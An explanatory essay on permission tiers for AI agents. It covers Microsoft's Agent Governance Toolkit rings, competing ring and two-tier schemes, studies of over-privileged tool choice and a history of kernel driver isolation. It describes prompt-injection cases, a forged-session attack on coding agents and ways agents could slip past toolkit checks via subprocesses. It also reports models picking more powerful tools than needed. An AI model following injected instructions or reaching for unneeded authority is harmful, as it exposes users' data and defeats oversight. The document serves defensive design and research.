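The usual reply is that the reviewer should supplement firmer limits. A sandbox and deny rules can rule out the worst outcomes without any judgment, and the reviewer handles the cases that fixed rules describe badly. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox or add narrow rules rather than make the reviewer more lenient.

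Companies that use auto mode combine these protections and still leave some decisions to people. Engineers at Nuro use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial. One cloud engineer there told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he didn't want an agent speaking on his behalf.

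## Schemes that give AI agents four rings

Microsoft modelled part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, on the rings of a processor. The open-source toolkit attaches to agents built with LangChain or another framework and checks each tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a "binary trusted and untrusted model" doesn't suit agents that keep changing. The toolkit therefore has four execution rings, and an agent moves between them as its trust score changes.

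Microsoft's *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026) rejects giving each agent the fixed permissions of a role, such as analyst or administrator, because a fixed role doesn't reflect whether anyone can undo an action or whether the agent has recently lost trust. Using rings also meant the designers didn't have to invent many separate roles for agents. They accepted that four rings are coarse and left detailed permissions to other parts of the toolkit.

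### Matching an agent to an action

Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the score falls when the agent breaks a rule and can recover if it then behaves well. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification from May, turns the score into a ring:

- A score above 0.95, together with consensus, gives ring 1.
- A score above 0.60 gives ring 2.
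- Any other score gives ring 3, the sandbox.

No score gives an agent access to ring 0, which is for changing the toolkit's own settings. A human engineer has to approve those changes through a separate channel.

The specification also works out which ring an action needs. Administrative actions need ring 0. Actions that change something and that nobody can undo need ring 1. Read-only actions need ring 3, and everything else needs ring 2. Apart from ring 0 actions, which agents can never perform, the toolkit allows an action if:

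agent's ring number ≤ action's ring number

Suppose an agent with a score of 0.72, and therefore in ring 2, is arranging a meeting:

1. It reads the user's calendar. This is read-only and needs ring 3, so the toolkit allows it.
2. It adds an event. The calendar service can remove the event again, so the action needs ring 2 and the toolkit allows it.
3. It emails an invitation to somebody outside the company. Nobody can recall the email, so the action needs ring 1 and the toolkit refuses.

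A second check limits what the agent can touch while it works. These are the specification's defaults:

| Ring | Network | Files | Can start other programs | Tools at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | all | yes | 32 |
| 1 | yes | all | yes | 16 |
| 2 | listed destinations | the agent's own folders and any others granted to it | yes | 8 |
| 3 | no | none | no | 2 |

The two checks can conflict. In Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the toolkit, reading a file requires only ring 3, but the default limits give ring 3 no access to files. If a developer applies both checks, an agent in ring 3 can't read a file. The specification also treats an empty list of network destinations as permission to reach any destination, so an administrator who leaves ring 2's list empty gives it the same network access as ring 1.

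### How many rings agents can occupy

The toolkit declares four rings. Three are open to agents, and fewer are open to an agent that is just starting. Agents work in sessions, and Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the documentation for the package that contains the rings, gives 0.60 as the default minimum trust score for joining a session. Ring 2 starts just above 0.60, so nearly every agent allowed to join already scores too high for ring 3.

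| Ring | How an agent gets there under the defaults |
|---|---|
| 0 | it can't |
| 1 | a score above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 2 | a score above 0.60 |
| 3 | a score of exactly 0.60 on joining, or a lower score later in the session |

In practice, therefore, an agent can join in one of two rings, or in only one if its score is not near-perfect. If its score falls during a session, the specification recommends moving it down, which brings Ring 3 into use. A whole session can thus have three effective rings, with clearly different permissions.

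On most processors, the middle rings went unused. In Microsoft's scheme, the nearly empty ring is the outermost one, ring 3, which is meant for unknown agents. A diagram in the same documentation shows agents joining in ring 3 and moving up as they earn trust, but the default minimum score keeps unknown agents out of the session. If a more trusted agent vouches for a newcomer, the newcomer goes straight to ring 2. An administrator can let unknown agents into ring 3 by configuring a lower minimum score.

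Temporary elevation could make ring 1 easier to reach. Under the specification, an agent with a score of at least 0.85 and a sponsor's approval can request ring 1 for five minutes by default and an hour at most. According to the tutorial, however, the public preview always denies such requests, and elevation is reserved for a paid Enterprise edition. The May specification lists the edition as a reason for refusal but marks it for "future use", which suggests that a version following the specification would grant valid requests.

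Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, covers releases up to version 4.1.0, which was still a public preview, and mentions no change to elevation. Anyone who depends on elevation should test a request in their installed version.

### Thresholds that disagree

A week after the launch, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog, gave quite different thresholds on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Dividing them by 1,000 makes them comparable with the others:

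| Document | Ring 0 | Ring 1 | Ring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May specification | never by score | above 0.95, plus consensus | above 0.60 |
| Tutorial | never by score | 0.95 or more, plus consensus | 0.60 or more |
| mosiddi's post | 0.90 or more | 0.70 or more | 0.40 or more |

An agent with a score of 0.92 would be in ring 2 under the specification, but under the blog post it would be in ring 0, where it could change the policies that govern it. The post describes the thresholds and the number of rings as configurable, whereas the specification requires exactly four rings. The difference between "above 0.60" and "0.60 or more" also matters. Under the tutorial's version, an agent that just meets the minimum score goes into ring 2, so no agent could join in ring 3.

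The rate limits also differ. The specification allows an agent in ring 3 five requests a second, or 300 a minute, while the tutorial allows ten a minute. An administrator therefore can't tell from a ring number what an agent may do without also knowing which version and settings are in use. The toolkit doesn't yet meet the first of the four conditions, the same meaning on every platform, even across its own documents.

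### Sensitive data and the lowest ring

The rule for read-only actions is the same whatever data the agent reads, so looking up the weather and looking up everyone's salary both need only ring 3. The specification lists the facts that the toolkit must record about each action, such as whether it is administrative and how fully it can be undone, but the list does not include the sensitivity of the data.

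The rule makes some sense for an agent in ring 3, because reading changes nothing and the agent has no network connection through which to send the salaries away. But most agents start in ring 2 or above, where they can read everything an agent in ring 3 can and also use the network. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent with permission to read a database and send Slack messages. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel, and each step would pass the toolkit's checks. Nobody could undo the leak, even though the read left the database unchanged.

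Microsoft could require ring 1 for sensitive reads, but then an agent that analyses salaries would need ring 1, where it could also delete records permanently. An agent that publishes software needs to take irreversible actions but has no reason to see salaries. Each agent needs a permission that the other doesn't, so, as with mutually suspicious programs in Multics, no ranking can give both exactly what they need.

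The trust score creates a problem that processor rings didn't have, because it measures an agent's record rather than what its current task requires. An agent with a score of 0.97 and the necessary consensus is in ring 1 even when it only has to find a free hour in a calendar, which violates least privilege. The score can also be out of date. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads, so an agent that has behaved well for months still has its high score when it opens a malicious web page and starts following the page's instructions.

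There is still a good argument for using scores. An agent that keeps breaking rules probably deserves less freedom, and a falling score can restrict it faster than an administrator would. That is useful even if the score is a poor guide to how much authority to grant in the first place.

Besides assigning rings, Microsoft lets developers list the tools that each agent may or may not use, and an action has to pass both checks. For the meeting agent, a list containing only the calendar tools would be much closer to what it needs than ring 2 is. The ring still limits the agent if the list is too broad, but matching authority to the task depends mostly on the list, which a developer has to write.

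### What a later release could fix

Several of the toolkit's weaknesses are specific to the preview version. Microsoft could settle on one set of thresholds, lower the minimum score for joining and make elevation work. The reference implementation can record a misbehaving agent's quarantine but doesn't yet enforce it. The policy engine allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies, although it denies access if an error occurs while it is checking one. Rubinlake also cites outside testers who judged the toolkit's architecture sound on paper but published 15 ways to bypass its controls.

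It is harder to add enforcement on every path. The toolkit runs as part of the application and checks tool calls, but ring 2 lets an agent start other programs, which could presumably open files or network connections without another tool call. Microsoft recommends containers and network rules underneath the toolkit to catch such escapes, so the rings need an operating-system boundary to be reliable.

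Microsoft is also working on policies that examine a sequence of actions, which could catch an agent that reads a customer list and then posts it. Those policies would have to track where data came from and where it is going, and a ring number can't represent either.

### Trust and Authority Rings

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a scheme that keeps four rings but uses them mainly to separate roles. Ring 0 is the security kernel, which checks every tool call. Ring 1 is for the person in charge. Agents can run only in ring 2, which is for those that coordinate or review work, and ring 3, which is for workers that are offline by default.

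An agent's exact rights come from a capability token, a signed record that lists its tools, folders, network destinations, time limit and call limit. When an agent starts a helper, it can give it a narrower token but not a broader one, in line with Surapani and colleagues' rule.

Two workers in ring 3 can therefore have different sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. One might be able to read the calendar, and the other to edit a single folder. The scheme has only two rings for agents, but the tokens allow far more than two sets of permissions.

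Hegelich and colleagues also give data two labels. One rates how far to trust the source, in four steps from trusted to untrusted, and the other marks the data as public or sensitive. The labels follow the data into files and to other agents. If one agent reads a password and writes it in a shared file, a second agent that opens the file also becomes subject to the "sensitive" label, and ring 0 blocks it from using the network. Removing suspicious formatting from the file can improve its trust label, but the file stays sensitive until the secret itself is removed or a person explicitly allows the file to be made public.

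This treats the salary problem directly, and one of the team's experiments shows why two labels work better than one. They wrote 12 attacks and 12 harmless coding jobs, each with five steps, and compared three policies:

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Harmless jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One mark for anything untrusted or sensitive | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
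| Separate labels for trust and sensitivity | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The single mark failed because reading a public bug report stopped the agent from editing code or running tests, just as reading a password did. With separate labels, an agent that had summarized the bug report could edit code and run isolated tests but still couldn't use the network.

The samples are small, and the same team designed the attacks and the defence. Even 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. In a larger test of single actions, ring 0 initially blocked 124 of 132 attacks and none of 120 harmless actions. It blocked all 132 only after the team added rules for the kinds of attack it missed, so the initial result is the better guide to new attacks. The tests used prepared tool calls instead of agents doing real work, and they didn't measure the effort needed to write the tokens and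 keep the labels accurate.

### SemaClaw's two tiers

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that has had two permission tiers from the start. Internal tools, such as those that search the agent's memory or manage its workspace, run without approval. External tools, which include file operations, calls to outside services and any connector the user has installed, need the user's consent for each call by default. The request appears in the user's Telegram chat or on a web page, where the user can approve, deny or change it.

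The designers argue that an agent that asked the user about every call would be unusable, and that internal tools are safe because they can't affect anything outside the agent. Their list of internal tools weakens the second claim, since it includes one for sending messages out. The messages may go only to the user's own chat, but if the tool can send text elsewhere, private data could leave without the user's approval.

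SemaClaw divides tools into two tiers by what they can reach, and an agent's good record doesn't change which tier applies. This rule is simple to explain and check. But a calendar connector always counts as external, so reading one event and deleting the whole calendar trigger the same kind of prompt, and the user has to distinguish between them. SemaClaw has no middle tier to lose, but its two tiers could still merge if the user approves everything.

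| Scheme | Declared tiers | Tiers in use for agents or their tools | What sets the detailed permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | four | two for agents on joining, three over a session | lists of tools for each agent |
| Trust and Authority Rings | four | two | a signed token for each agent |
| SemaClaw | two | two | the user's answer to each request |

The two ring schemes need something more precise than a ring to decide what an agent may do, much as the four-tier model for skills needed separate enforcement to keep reading apart from acting. A ring check also returns only a yes or no. *Assurance Governor* (Zagarella, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, observes that agent-governance systems commonly return a binary decision, and argues that riskier actions should require more assurance before they are taken.

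### No public evidence of use

There is no public evidence that any organization runs agents under four rings in its regular work. Rubinlake found no cited production deployments of Microsoft's toolkit and recommended a limited trial on one non-critical agent. The toolkit had about 6,180 stars on GitHub, which measure interest rather than use, and one person had contributed most of the code. Hegelich and colleagues report tests but no deployment.

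The toolkit is only eight months old, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that companies have rejected its rings. Wider adoption wouldn't show that they had accepted the rings either, because a company can use the toolkit without them. Microsoft lets developers install the policy engine by itself and warns that the full set of features, including the rings, may be "overkill" for simple uses.

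## What is lost when a semi-trusted tool must be trusted or refused

Without a usable middle tier, the owner of a computer has to give a semi-trusted tool full authority or do without it. Owners have faced this choice with device drivers for decades. Most drivers went into the kernel, which gave them full authority, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

### Faulty drivers and the kernel

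In 2001, Chou, Yang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, compared drivers with the rest of the Linux kernel. They ran automatic checkers on 21 versions of the code, each looking for violations of one rule, such as releasing every lock that the code acquires. Drivers made up about 70% of the newest version, so they would have had the most errors even if their authors were as careful as everyone else. The researchers therefore compared rates:

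error rate = errors found / places where the rule applied

For four of the checkers, the error rate in drivers was almost three times the rate in the rest of the kernel, and for errors with locks it was almost seven times as high. Chou and colleagues suggest this is because driver authors tend to know their device better than they know the operating system, and because drivers get less testing, since few sites own any particular device. Both reasons probably apply to connectors, whose authors know a calendar service better than they know each harness.

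The checkers found only simple coding errors, and the study gave each error equal weight. *Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis on versions from 2003 to 2010. Drivers still contained the most faults, but their fault rate had fallen below that of some other parts of the kernel.

An error matters more when it can bring down the whole machine. Swift, Bershad and Levy (2003), in *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems*, report that drivers caused 85% of recently reported failures in Windows XP. More than 35,000 different drivers were in use on XP desktops, far too many for Microsoft to test in every combination. Swift and colleagues built a system called Nooks to find out how many crashes they could prevent without rewriting the drivers. It works like this:

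1. The driver still runs in ring 0, but with its own page tables. It can read the kernel's memory and write only to its own.
2. When the driver calls the kernel, Nooks checks the arguments and copies any data that the driver may change.
3. Nooks keeps a list of the kernel resources that the driver is using.
4. If the driver fails, Nooks stops it, releases those resources, and loads and starts the driver again.

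The team ran 2,000 trials, inserting five random bugs each time into a driver or another kernel extension. Ordinary Linux crashed 317 times, but with Nooks the same bugs caused only four crashes. Nooks was less effective when an extension stopped working without crashing the system, because it often couldn't detect the problem. It reduced those failures from 512 to 212.

The slowdown depended on how often the extension and the kernel called each other. Playing music was no slower, network transfers lost up to a tenth of their speed, and a web server running inside the kernel lost more than half.

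The bugs were artificial, so Nooks might not prevent 99% of real crashes, but the trials show that isolating an extension and restarting it after a failure can together prevent most of the crashes that such bugs cause. Nooks protects only against mistakes, because a malicious driver in ring 0 can replace its page tables and write anywhere in memory. Linux never adopted Nooks, and its drivers can still write to the kernel's memory.

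### The CrowdStrike failure

Security software is also semi-trusted. It needs to observe every program on a computer but not to alter the kernel's own data. CrowdStrike's Falcon nevertheless had a driver in the Windows kernel, partly so it could start early and resist tampering.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a file of new detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon's driver tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and somebody had to delete the file from each one by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly.

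Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's driver, but the certification did not cover the rule files that CrowdStrike sent later. Connectors have a similar weakness. After a user approves one, its developer can change the program on a remote server without the user installing anything.

Microsoft responded by building a way for security products to do more of their work in user mode. Security companies could choose whether to use it. RCPmag's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) reported that a private preview would begin in July 2025 for partners including CrowdStrike, ESET and Sophos. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft's David Weston described the early version as closer to a minimum viable product.

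The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Microsoft says it reduces reliance on kernel-mode components, so products may still keep some of them. Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, reports that Microsoft Defender, ESET and Falcon have dates for adopting the platform, so the move is still under way. Microsoft took 28 months after the failure to release an alternative, partly because existing products depended on kernel access.

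### Four losses with connectors and skills

A harness loads connectors to extend what an agent can reach, so Li and colleagues compare them to device drivers. A connector may hold a token that gives access to a user's whole account, though it doesn't usually run in the kernel. A skill can use whatever tools the agent already has.

Full trust means a tool's faults are no longer contained. Suppose a calendar connector has a bug that turns "delete this event" into "delete this calendar". If its token only allows it to read and add events, the calendar service rejects the request. If the token covers the whole account, the request is valid, so the service deletes the calendar without raising an alarm.

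Restarting the connector doesn't bring the calendar back. Swift and colleagues had the same problem with a file system. Nooks could restart it after a failure, but in 90% of cases some files on the disk were lost or damaged. Saving pending changes to the disk before restarting reduced this to 10%. Containment is most valuable for tools that change lasting data, because that data may be impossible to recover.

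Full trust also removes the limit on what an attacker can do through a tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but an older type of token that covers all the user's projects gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes. In a reported attack, instructions hidden in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. A token restricted to reading that public project would have prevented this.

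An agent can give people more authority than they have. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company agent that serves every developer through one powerful account. A developer without access to a project can ask the agent to fetch that project's code. An attacker who steals the developer's password can do the same. Goel recommends tokens limited to the requester's permissions.

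Audit records become less useful too. If ten connectors share one token and a meeting disappears, the calendar's log shows only that the user's account deleted it, so an investigator has to consider the user and all ten connectors. With separate tokens, the log identifies the connector, and the investigator can rule out any that had no permission to delete. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each important action to the person who authorized it and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow this and also keep agents within the authority they were delegated.

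The agent's own records are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues inserted a forged entry into saved sessions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and all three loaded it as a message from the user when they resumed. An investigator therefore needs records that the agent can't change, such as the calendar service's log, but those are only as specific as the token.

Refusing the tool avoids these three losses, but the user also gives up the work it could have done safely. The GitHub user in Parkinson and colleagues' example could safely let the agent summarize issues, even if they didn't trust it to change code. If the only choices are a broad token and no token, they may give up the summary too. A single narrow token wouldn't serve them for long either, because their next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

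People often choose the broad grant. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security company's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more authority than they needed. GitHub lets developers restrict a workflow's permissions, so these losses can occur even where a narrower grant is available.

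### Counting the unneeded permissions

A small calculation shows how much a middle tier can help. Suppose an agent has ten tools, and each needs three of the 30 permissions that exist. If each permission a tool holds counts as one tool-permission pair, the tools need 10 × 3 = 30 pairs.

If the owner fully trusts every tool, they hold 10 × 30 = 300 pairs, and 270 of those serve no purpose. Now add a middle tier with ten permissions that covers everything eight of the tools need. The other two each need something outside it, so they still get full trust. For *n* tools, *m* of which fit a middle tier with *k* of the *P* permissions, the total is:

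pairs granted = *m* × *k* + (*n* − *m*) × *P*

Here that is 8 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 140. The owner could also refuse the two tools that don't fit or write a separate list for each tool.

| Arrangement | Pairs granted | Pairs not needed | Tools that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust every tool | 300 | 270 | 10 |
| Middle tier for eight, full trust for two | 140 | 110 | 10 |
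| Middle tier for eight, refuse two | 80 | 56 | 8 |
| Separate permissions for each tool | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The middle tier removes 160 unneeded pairs without stopping any tool from working. Most of that benefit depends on how many tools fit the tier. If only three did, the total would be 3 × 10 + 7 × 30 = 240. This example illustrates the fourth condition, that the tier must match what tools need.

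Giving each tool its own permission list is the most precise arrangement, but it takes the most work. With ten tools and 30 permissions, someone has to make 300 decisions about which tool needs which permission. The middle tier takes about 40 decisions, one for each permission and one to assign each tool. A tier that leaves 110 unneeded tool-permission pairs may therefore be reasonable for an owner who would otherwise trust every tool fully.

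The benefit of a middle tier also depends on what an attacker takes over. An attacker who takes over one tool at random gets all 30 permissions under full trust, an average of 14 with the middle tier, and an average of three with separate lists. If the attacker takes over the model and can use everything its tools hold, the middle tier gives no protection, because the two fully trusted tools still provide all 30 permissions. Separate lists would limit the attacker to 16, made up of the ten in the middle tier and up to six others that the remaining two tools need. Refusing those two tools would reduce the limit to ten.

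A count of pairs leaves out how dangerous each permission is, how permissions combine and how long a tool holds them. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent borrow extra permissions for a limited period, using up part of a budget each time. In their simulation, an agent fixing a build holds permission to change code for six minutes, rather than the 20 minutes it would have held it if the permission had been granted at the start. The simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test whether real agents would return permissions early.

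### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Unneeded authority would matter less if agents left it unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. In one example, an agent can answer a question about a user's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with a broader one that also opens email and files.

The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful. Two AI models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns and could retry the same tool, switch to another or stop.

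If *p*(*t*) is the privilege level of tool *t*, the study counts a choice of *t* as over-privileged when:

*p*(*s*) < *p*(*t*) for some sufficient tool *s* that the agent has not yet tried

Six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

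The models chose powerful tools more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. The models often responded to temporary errors as if more authority would help, although such errors give no reason to think so.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two models. Both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

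A follow-up tested whether agents choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and also tried a general instruction to use the least privilege necessary. Labels alone had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

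| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the first figure but barely changed the second. The model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry.

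Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. With nothing extra, it used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios but completed 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. A low rate of over-privileged choices can therefore mean the agent did less work.

Both studies used simulated tools, and almost every test began with deliberate failures. Models would probably use powerful tools less often in real work, where most calls succeed. Without failures, two of the small models in the follow-up used powerful tools in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. Newer models may also behave differently. Goel found a similar tendency in a much smaller test of one model, in which the agent used a shell in four of ten runs when its file tools were enough.

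Even a low rate adds up for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls. If the harness withholds the three powerful tools, the agent cannot choose them. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend using labels in addition to enforcement, not instead of it.

### The case for two levels

People can understand two levels and check whether they work. Butler Lampson, who devised the access matrix, argued in his 2009 column *Usable Security* that security measures bother users and still leave computers insecure because users have no simple model of security. In a 2005 talk, he proposed dividing a person's computing into a green part for valuable data and accountable parties and a red part for everything else. A user can remember that the payroll belongs in the green part and an unknown website in the red part, but few users could correctly sort ten connectors into five tiers.

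Fewer levels also mean fewer boundaries to test. If an agent can reach a file by four routes, a two-level scheme needs four tests for that file because it has one boundary. Four ranked tiers have three boundaries and need 12, and ten tools with separate permissions need 40. The designers have to repeat the tests whenever they add a route, and missing one route can leave two tiers with the same access in practice.

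A tier that doesn't work can be worse than no tier, because people rely on it. Suppose the owner in the earlier example would trust five of the ten tools and refuse the rest if those were the only choices. The trusted tools would hold 5 × 30 = 150 pairs, and the owner would know which tools had full access. Now suppose the owner instead admits all ten tools to a middle tier, expecting them to hold 100 pairs in total. If a gap in the tier gives every tool full access, they hold 300 pairs, twice as many as they would have held without the tier.

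Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, made a more basic objection in 2007. In *Some Thoughts on Security after Ten Years of qmail 1.0*, he called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that reducing a program's privileges may limit the damage from a security hole but almost never fixes the hole. He wanted programmers to reduce the amount of code users have to trust. For example, a program that decodes images can run in isolation, receiving only the compressed file and returning only a picture. An attacker who takes over the decoder can produce the wrong picture but can't read the user's mail.

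Bernstein's objection applies to the calendar connector. Even with only the permissions it needs, the connector can reveal every meeting to a stranger or fill the calendar with false ones. Least privilege protects everything except the calendar, which may be what the user cares about most.

This is a strong argument against treating a middle tier as proof of safety, but a weaker one for doing without a middle tier. Bernstein proposes fixing holes and removing trusted code instead. Developers can fix the bug that crashed Falcon, but they can't yet fix a model's tendency to confuse instructions with data, so much of what they can do is limit the damage. Lampson's argument is about what users have to understand, and a system can keep that simple while enforcing finer rules underneath. Android does this by keeping apps' files apart without asking the user about each one.

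The two-level approach can also handle some semi-trusted tools if developers split them in two. An untrusted connector could read a copy of the user's free hours and propose a meeting, and a small trusted program could then check the proposal and add the meeting to the calendar. The connector would never have permission to change anything, much as a text editor never controls the disk. The trusted program would be short enough to review, but somebody would have to write one for each service and decide which proposals it should accept.

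## How additional levels returned outside the rings

Windows and Linux still use two rings, but the computers they run on have long had more than two levels of trust. Processor makers added levels below the kernel, and software developers divided user mode into many confined parts. Agent developers are now trying both approaches.

### Virtual machines

Many companies wanted to run several operating systems on one computer. *Intel Virtualization Technology* (Uhlig, Neiger and colleagues, 2005) gives three reasons: a break-in or crash would affect only one of the systems, one server could do the work of several underused ones, and a company could move a running system to another machine.

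The hypervisor needed ring 0 for itself, but running guests in a different ring, as Xen did with ring 1, caused problems even where memory protection worked. Neiger, Santoni and colleagues (2006) explain that a guest could discover its real ring by saving a register that contains the ring number. Several instructions that read the processor's control tables also worked in every ring, so the hypervisor could not intercept them and supply the values the guest expected. Xen's developers avoided these problems by modifying the guest's code, which at the time ruled out running Windows as a guest.

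Intel's solution, VT-x, left the rings alone and added a separate setting. The hypervisor runs in root operation and its guests run in non-root operation, and each has all four rings. A guest then runs like this:

1. The hypervisor fills in a control structure that lists which instructions and events should stop the guest, and then starts it.
2. The guest's kernel runs in ring 0 and its applications run in ring 3, as their developers intended. Most instructions run directly on the processor.
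3. The guest tries something on the list, such as using a device port that the hypervisor controls. The processor saves the guest's state and switches to the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor imitates the operation or refuses it, and then restarts the guest.

*Intel VMX technology*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pisa, describes the new modes as "orthogonal" to kernel and user mode, which gives four combinations. A guest kernel has full authority over its own virtual machine and none over the others, which is what an operating system needs. Rings 1 and 2 never matched a need so closely. AMD's version is similar but incompatible, so a hypervisor needs code for both. The few teams that write hypervisors do that work, and the many people who write operating systems and applications don't have to change anything.

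### Firmware, secure worlds and a second Windows kernel

System management mode is older than VT-x. Intel introduced it in 1990 with a processor for laptops, because laptop makers needed to manage power under whatever operating system the customer installed. A special interrupt suspends the operating system and runs the maker's firmware from memory that the operating system cannot read. The firmware has access to the whole machine, far more than power management requires. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can take control from beneath both the kernel and the hypervisor.

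Arm processors, including those in nearly all phones, number their levels upward. Applications run at exception level 0, the kernel at 1, a hypervisor at 2 and firmware at 3. Arm also provides a secure world with its own applications and kernel. Phone makers wanted to keep payment keys and fingerprint data safe even if an attacker took over Android. When Android needs a fingerprint checked, its kernel uses a special instruction to call the firmware at level 3, which switches the processor to the secure world. Android gets the result but cannot read the stored fingerprint.

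Microsoft wanted similar protection for sign-in secrets on PCs. Its *Virtual Secure Mode* describes virtual trust levels, which the Windows hypervisor enforces by controlling what memory each level can access. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, explains that ordinary Windows runs in level 0 and a small secure environment runs in level 1, each with its own kernel and user mode. Software in level 0 can call level 1 only from ring 0, and code in level 1 controls when the call returns. An attacker who controls the ordinary kernel still can't read the secrets in level 1.

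The design allows up to 16 virtual trust levels, but Microsoft's documentation lists only two as implemented. Microsoft controls both the hypervisor and the operating system, yet it has apparently found little use for the other 14.

| Level | Is it available where its software runs? | Is it enforced on every path? | Is it cheap to operate? | What does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root and non-root operation | yes, on most modern PCs and servers | yes, if the hypervisor also controls the guest's memory and devices | yes, since guests need no changes | a whole operating system |
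| System management mode | yes, on PCs | yes, if the firmware locks its memory | yes, apart from short pauses | firmware, but too broadly |
| Arm's secure world | yes, on most phones | yes, the hardware keeps normal software out | yes for app developers | keys and fingerprint checks |
| Windows virtual trust levels | yes, on PCs that support virtualization | yes, against software in level 0 | mostly, though some old drivers are incompatible | sign-in secrets and security checks |

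These ratings cover only the designs, and attackers have found bugs in actual hypervisors and firmware. Rings 1 and 2 did worse on most of the conditions. Programmers had to move existing drivers and services out of the kernel to use those rings, and gained little protection in flat memory. The newer levels were added beneath existing software, so most of it didn't have to change.

### Dividing user mode by component

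Programmers who wanted to confine part of an application usually put it in a separate process. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, runs the code that interprets web pages in processes with very few rights. Such a process cannot open the user's files itself and has to request access from the main browser process, which can refuse. Chrome later began giving different websites separate processes, so that code from a hostile site could not read a bank's page. Neither site's process outranks the other, and each holds data that the other must not see.

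Mandatory access control gives the kernel a policy that programs and ordinary users cannot relax. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released for Linux in 2000, attaches labels to processes and files. A policy might let a web server read web pages and accept connections but not open anyone's mail, even if the server runs as root. Such policies are hard to write, and many administrators turned SELinux off. Android avoids the problem because Google and the phone makers write the policy, so users never see it.

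Some device drivers also moved out of the kernel into user mode, where Windows now runs printer drivers. A faulty driver there could still tell its device to overwrite the kernel, because many devices write to memory directly. Modern computers prevent this with an IOMMU, a component that limits which memory each device can reach.

All three methods need only kernel mode and user mode from the processor, so they are available almost everywhere. None requires ranking the components. Their weakness is that they all depend on one kernel, so Microsoft put its most sensitive secrets where the kernel cannot access them.

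### Containers, accounts and tool grants for agents

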